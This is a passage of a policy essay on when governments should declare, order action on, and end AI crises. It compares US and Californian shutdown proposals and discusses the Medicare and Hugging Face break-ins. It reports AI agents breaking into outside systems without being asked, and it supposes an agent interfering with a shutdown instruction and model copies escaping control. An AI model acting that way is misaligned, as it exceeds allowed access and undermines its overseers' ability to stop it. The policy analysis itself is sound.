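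This result assumes that a full response prevents all the damage. If it prevents only half, the break-even probability rises to about 2%, and acting on every flag is no longer worthwhile. The same happens if a false alarm costs $100 million. If the team wrongly flags 10% of ordinary incidents instead of 5%, the probability that a flagged incident is a crisis falls to 0.9%, which is also too low. Nobody knows the true values for AI, because there have been too few crises to estimate how often an incident becomes one.

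The calculation also assumes that people respond as well to the fiftieth alarm as to the first. A country with 1,000 AI incidents a year would have about one alarm a week but only one real crisis a year. After a few months of weekly alarms, hospitals would probably stop cancelling operations when the government told them to, and the response to a real crisis would prevent much less of the damage.

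Graded levels avoid most of this problem. Suppose the government first spends $500,000 on each flagged incident to call the developer, save the logs and warn the organisations most at risk. By the next day, this check confirms 90% of the flagged crises and dismisses 95% of the false alarms. Only 331 incidents then get a full response, and 81 of them, about a quarter, are real crises.

| Policy, per 100,000 incidents | Checks | False alarms | Missed crises | Total cost |
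|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | $0 | $0 | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Full response to every flag | $0 | $250 billion | $50 billion | $300 billion |
| Check first, then respond | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion | $95 billion | $110 billion |

Checking first misses nine more crises but avoids more than 4,700 false alarms. It also takes a day, and the table doesn't count any damage from that delay. If the delay increased the damage from each of the 81 crises by a tenth, the total cost would rise to about $150 billion, still half the cost of responding fully to every flag. Checking first would lose its advantage only if a day's delay eliminated nearly half of what the response could have saved. That could happen when an AI agent is spreading to more hospitals every minute, and officials should then skip the check.

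The check has to bring in new information. If the team flagged an incident because of news reports, reading more of them won't rule out 95% of the false alarms, but checking the developer's logs might. Officials also need a deadline at each level, or they can avoid a difficult decision by saying they are still checking.

### The Medicare portal

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows how much time can pass before officials know there is an incident to assess. OpenAI's agent got into the portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days later, and a hearing on the breach took place on 6 October.

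OpenAI found out about the incident 44 to 74 days into the 84-day period, depending on the date in August, and took the remaining 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Ortega's proposal would give a developer 24 hours to report an incident after discovering it, but the proposal covers systems available to the public, and this agent was internal.

The WHO's questions, adapted to AI, would probably have required a notification, because two yes answers are enough. The breach may not have been serious, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But it was certainly unusual, and there was a significant risk that it would happen elsewhere, because the agent had already tried another Australian government site. OpenAI could have answered yes on both of those points in August without deciding whether Australia had a crisis.

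By then the company also had evidence of a pattern. It had known since 20 July that its agents were the likely source of the break-in at Hugging Face, which began 23 days after the Medicare breach. In both cases, agents had broken into an outside organisation's systems without anyone asking them to. The 23-day gap is well within the framework's 90-day window for the same behaviour. Australian officials could not have connected the two events, because they knew only about Hugging Face.

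The government responded in September with a taskforce and a rapid review, neither of which amounts to crisis coordination. It is unclear whether officials activated any part of the national crisis framework. On the facts now known, they had little reason to. But an official who read OpenAI's email on 10 September could not yet have known whether patients' records were safe or whether the agent had entered other government systems. The sensible first step would have been to call OpenAI that day, search other agencies' logs, and inform ministers in case the search found something. A better threshold inside the government could have shortened the delay by at most its last nine days, because Australia could not have learned of the breach in June unless OpenAI had noticed it then.

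## Who may declare a crisis, and when it ends

OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal gave Australian officials enough reason to phone the company, but it didn't give anyone enough reason to shut down a model that hospitals and banks depend on. Whether a threshold is too low therefore depends on what happens once an event reaches it.

The AI Kill Switch bill uses the same definition of a covered incident for reports and shutdown orders. The incident in which an agent wasted £4 on a train ticket would therefore be grounds for some kind of order against the company. The order would have to be proportionate, but the US Secretary of Homeland Security would be the first to judge whether it was.

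California may set separate thresholds for reporting an AI incident and ordering a shutdown. SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting, and advocates of regulation want the state to lower it to cover events like the recent break-ins by AI agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November 2026 a state report recommended widening the reporting requirement and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also proposed a power to order shutdowns, with a much higher threshold. The higher threshold seems right because officials can ignore a needless report but can't undo the disruption from a needless shutdown, such as days lost at a hospital.

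In Australia, declaring a crisis mainly determines who leads the response and which powers ministers have, and it need not affect any company. The American proposals omit this step and provide directly for orders against developers.

### Who knows enough to decide

The developer usually knows the most and can act fastest, because it has the logs and controls the servers. But it also has a lot to lose, and its lawyers would worry that announcing a crisis could help the other side in a lawsuit. In the week that California released its report, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents, CalMatters reports.

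Developers do sometimes delay their own work for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). But announcing a delay is much less embarrassing than admitting that a model is out of control. A developer might also be quicker to warn about a competitor's model than about its own.

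A technical institute, such as Australia's AI Safety Institute, has less to gain from declaring a crisis or from declining to. If the developer gives it access, it can read the logs and test the model. But it can't see how many hospitals are running out of oxygen or what the intelligence agencies know about the attacker. Private evaluators may not be fully independent. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. One remedy California has proposed is to have state officials choose which auditor examines which company.

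A minister or governor can see the consequences and the intelligence, and voters can remove one who decides badly. But politicians also have their own interests. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, promoted the shutdown proposals in Washington while many people expected him to run for president. In RAND Europe's exercises, by contrast, the players' government had a reason not to declare a crisis, because it had backed the developer.

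A minister's power also depends on where the developer is based. Australia could declare a national emergency over an OpenAI agent and still have to ask OpenAI, or the American government, to stop the agent.

An international body would have even less direct access to the evidence. The United Nations, which Truby wants to coordinate the response to the worst events, would know mostly what its members chose to report, and it couldn't switch off a model. But it could recognize that similar failures were happening in different countries, which a single government may not be able to do.

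The United States and China, which have the most advanced models, have begun with a smaller step. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

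The two countries appear to have no published agreement on which incidents they must report to each other. Without one, each government must decide for itself whether an event is worth a call, and it may prefer to keep quiet about a failure in one of its own military projects. A short list, like the WHO's list of diseases that must be reported, would help. It might include the theft of a powerful model's weights and any AI agent attacking computers in the other country. Officials could then make the call without admitting that they had a crisis.

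Within a country, it seems best to require the developer to stop its own system as soon as it sees the danger, have the technical institute establish the facts, and let an elected official decide whether to declare a crisis. California's report comes close to this. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the report makes the developer responsible for containing a problem first, and the state would step in only in exceptional cases where the company can't or won't act.

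### "Has occurred" and "imminent"

Under the Kill Switch bill, the Secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could then order the company to stop the system from answering requests, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down. The company would carry out the order itself, Anadolu Agency notes, as the bill wouldn't give officials direct control of the system. The company would also have to save the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

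The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider the order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it filed within 60 days. A quick court review would reduce the problem of the Secretary hearing the first appeal against their own order, but the US House of Representatives text gives the court no deadline.

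California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes letting officials halt a model if they have compelling evidence that a catastrophe is imminent or that people are at serious risk of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The legislature would have to pass a law before anyone had this power.

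"Has occurred" is not always a stricter test than "imminent". Suppose somebody publishes a trick that makes a popular model explain to anyone how to make a nerve agent, and the developer refuses to restrict the model. California's proposal would let officials with good evidence act that day. The federal bill would probably make them wait, because the model is doing what its users ask and nobody has died.

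Suppose an agent sorting photographs interferes with a shutdown instruction, and an engineer unplugs it a minute later. If the agent runs on a large enough model, a covered incident has occurred and the Secretary could issue an order. Nothing catastrophic is imminent, so California's officials would have reason to act only if the agent's behaviour suggested a serious risk of losing control.

Under another part of the federal bill, the Secretary would have to consider, when writing rules for companies, requiring graduated measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. These include slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. But such a rule would only ensure that companies could take these steps. The Secretary could still order them only after an incident had occurred.

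Most of the other American proposals would let the government act before harm occurs. Representative Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act, which she and two colleagues outlined in November, would allow the government to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under a proposed California ballot initiative, a commission could issue emergency orders to address "imminent catastrophic harm", according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

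Anthropic's own draft federal bill would give the government a narrower power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

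| Proposal | What officials must show | Who decides | Who else can stop the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch bill | A covered incident "has occurred" | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal appeals court |
| California report | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of loss of human control | State officials | A court, which could suspend the order while it considers the case |
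| Anthropic's draft bill | A near-term risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, from one of three sources | A federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request | Nobody needs to, since the judge can refuse the request |

A court can't easily check a claim that a danger is "imminent", because the claim is a prediction, and a disaster that officials claim to have prevented leaves none of the logs that an actual incident would. Anthropic's draft deals with this by involving a judge at the start. That is a strong safeguard when the danger will take weeks to develop, but it would work poorly if agents were spreading from one hospital to the next in a single night. The draft would also protect Anthropic from the kind of order it had received a few months earlier.

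### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Department of Commerce used export controls to stop foreigners from using them. The directive invoked "national security authorities" and applied to all foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic employees, according to the company's account in IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. The freeze took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign.

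The department acted after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic said it had examined a demonstration of the alleged method and found only minor weaknesses, of a kind that other publicly available systems also had (Outlook Business, 2026, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the officials may have had secret evidence.

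The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5, and the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, said he was satisfied that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

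Under the terms in Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and releases for these models "and future models". The last promise went well beyond the problem that had prompted the order, so an emergency measure had given the government a say in Anthropic's later releases. Lutnick also wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", language an official might use to describe a licensing scheme.

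The case shows that a government can act on a threat to national security without defining an AI crisis. None of the three proposals in the table would clearly have allowed this order. There was no known covered incident, and if Anthropic was right about the weaknesses, there was no compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe either. But a narrow new power would not restrain officials who can still use a broader existing one. Sometimes officials don't need a legal power at all. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

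### The civil-liberties objection

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that fear of AI could make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurred. It cited a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Many American states let a governor declare an emergency over almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. The governor may then be able to suspend regulations, restrict people's movement and take over private property.

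Cato wants legislators to limit emergency powers now, because several states did so only after governors had used them during COVID-19. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

Cato proposes that a governor should need objective findings to declare an AI crisis, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety wouldn't be enough, nor would a developer's internal warning that nobody else had examined. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. An approved declaration would still expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would list which powers apply to AI and leave out the most sweeping ones.

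The time limits are the best part of this approach. They don't hinder the government in the first hours, and they force it to explain itself while people still remember what it said at the start. Commerce's order wasn't a governor's declaration, but a 14-day limit would have expired on 26 June, the day the department first relaxed the controls. The department would then have had to justify keeping Fable 5 off the market for the final few days or lift the remaining controls.

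Cato's requirement for independent findings is harder to defend, because the findings must come before the declaration and could delay it. Cato answers worries about speed by saying a governor could still respond in the first hours. The legislature's vote would not prevent that, since it comes later, but waiting for the findings could. In the Hugging Face case, METR published its independent account 37 days after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. A preliminary check would be much quicker, but it would still need OpenAI's records.

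Sometimes a developer's warning is the only evidence of a crisis. If a company reported that several hundred of its agents were breaking into hospital computer systems and it couldn't stop them, it would be unreasonable to wait for an institute to confirm it. Officials have good reason to believe a company that reports something so damaging to itself, but less reason to believe one that reports a serious danger in a competitor's model. A law could let a developer's report about its own system justify an emergency order for, say, three days, and require an independent finding to extend it.

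The 14-day vote has a similar problem, because legislators may have to rely on the same records, some of them secret. A committee that can hear secret evidence could examine the records first. That wouldn't satisfy everyone, but it would be better than asking the whole legislature to take the governor's word.

### When the danger doesn't go away

The proposals cover how a crisis ends in much less detail. The Kill Switch bill has no rule for ending an order. The Secretary could presumably withdraw one, but a company that fixed its model three months after the order would have missed the deadlines for filing a petition and for going to court. Officials would check that the company had obeyed the order, but that check would not establish whether the system was safe to turn on again.

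California's report would require officials to rescind an order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. This works well for a faulty pumping agent, because engineers can find the fault, test the correction and restart the pumps.

It works badly when copies of a model are outside the developer's control. Suppose there are 20 stolen copies, and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A second search of the same quality would raise that to 82%, and a third to 98%. Even these figures are optimistic, because a copy hidden well enough to escape the first search will probably escape the second, and whoever has it can make more.

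No one can realistically find every copy of an open-weight model. Al Bayan reports that the California report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Somani and colleagues write that people can modify open models with little oversight, so the copies may no longer behave like the original. If a crisis lasts until the danger has gone, a crisis over a dangerous open-weight model would never end, and neither would any emergency powers that came with it.

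Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into containing the system and neutralising the threat. A government might contain the system without neutralising the threat, for example by blocking an agent's known routes into hospitals while a copy of it survives somewhere. The government needs a way to end the crisis at that point.

Australia's definition of a crisis suggests a test for when one ends. If an event becomes a crisis when it needs an immediate national response outside ordinary arrangements, the crisis is over when ordinary arrangements can handle what remains. Suppose thieves still have a model that is very good at attacking hospital software, but the hospitals have repaired the weaknesses it could find and the police have a permanent team looking for it. The danger is still real, but ministers no longer need to meet about it daily. A new attack that the repairs didn't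 stop could start another crisis.

A government might describe a danger as routine because it is tired of dealing with it or because an election is coming. To make that harder, the government could publish what danger remains, who is now responsible for it, and what would make ministers declare a crisis again.

An order against a company may need to end before the crisis does. After a model is stolen, the government might order the developer to suspend its own version while engineers check whether the thieves left anything behind. Once the engineers have finished, keeping that version off would inconvenience customers and do nothing about the stolen copies. The government should then let the developer switch it back on, even if the police are still looking for the copies.
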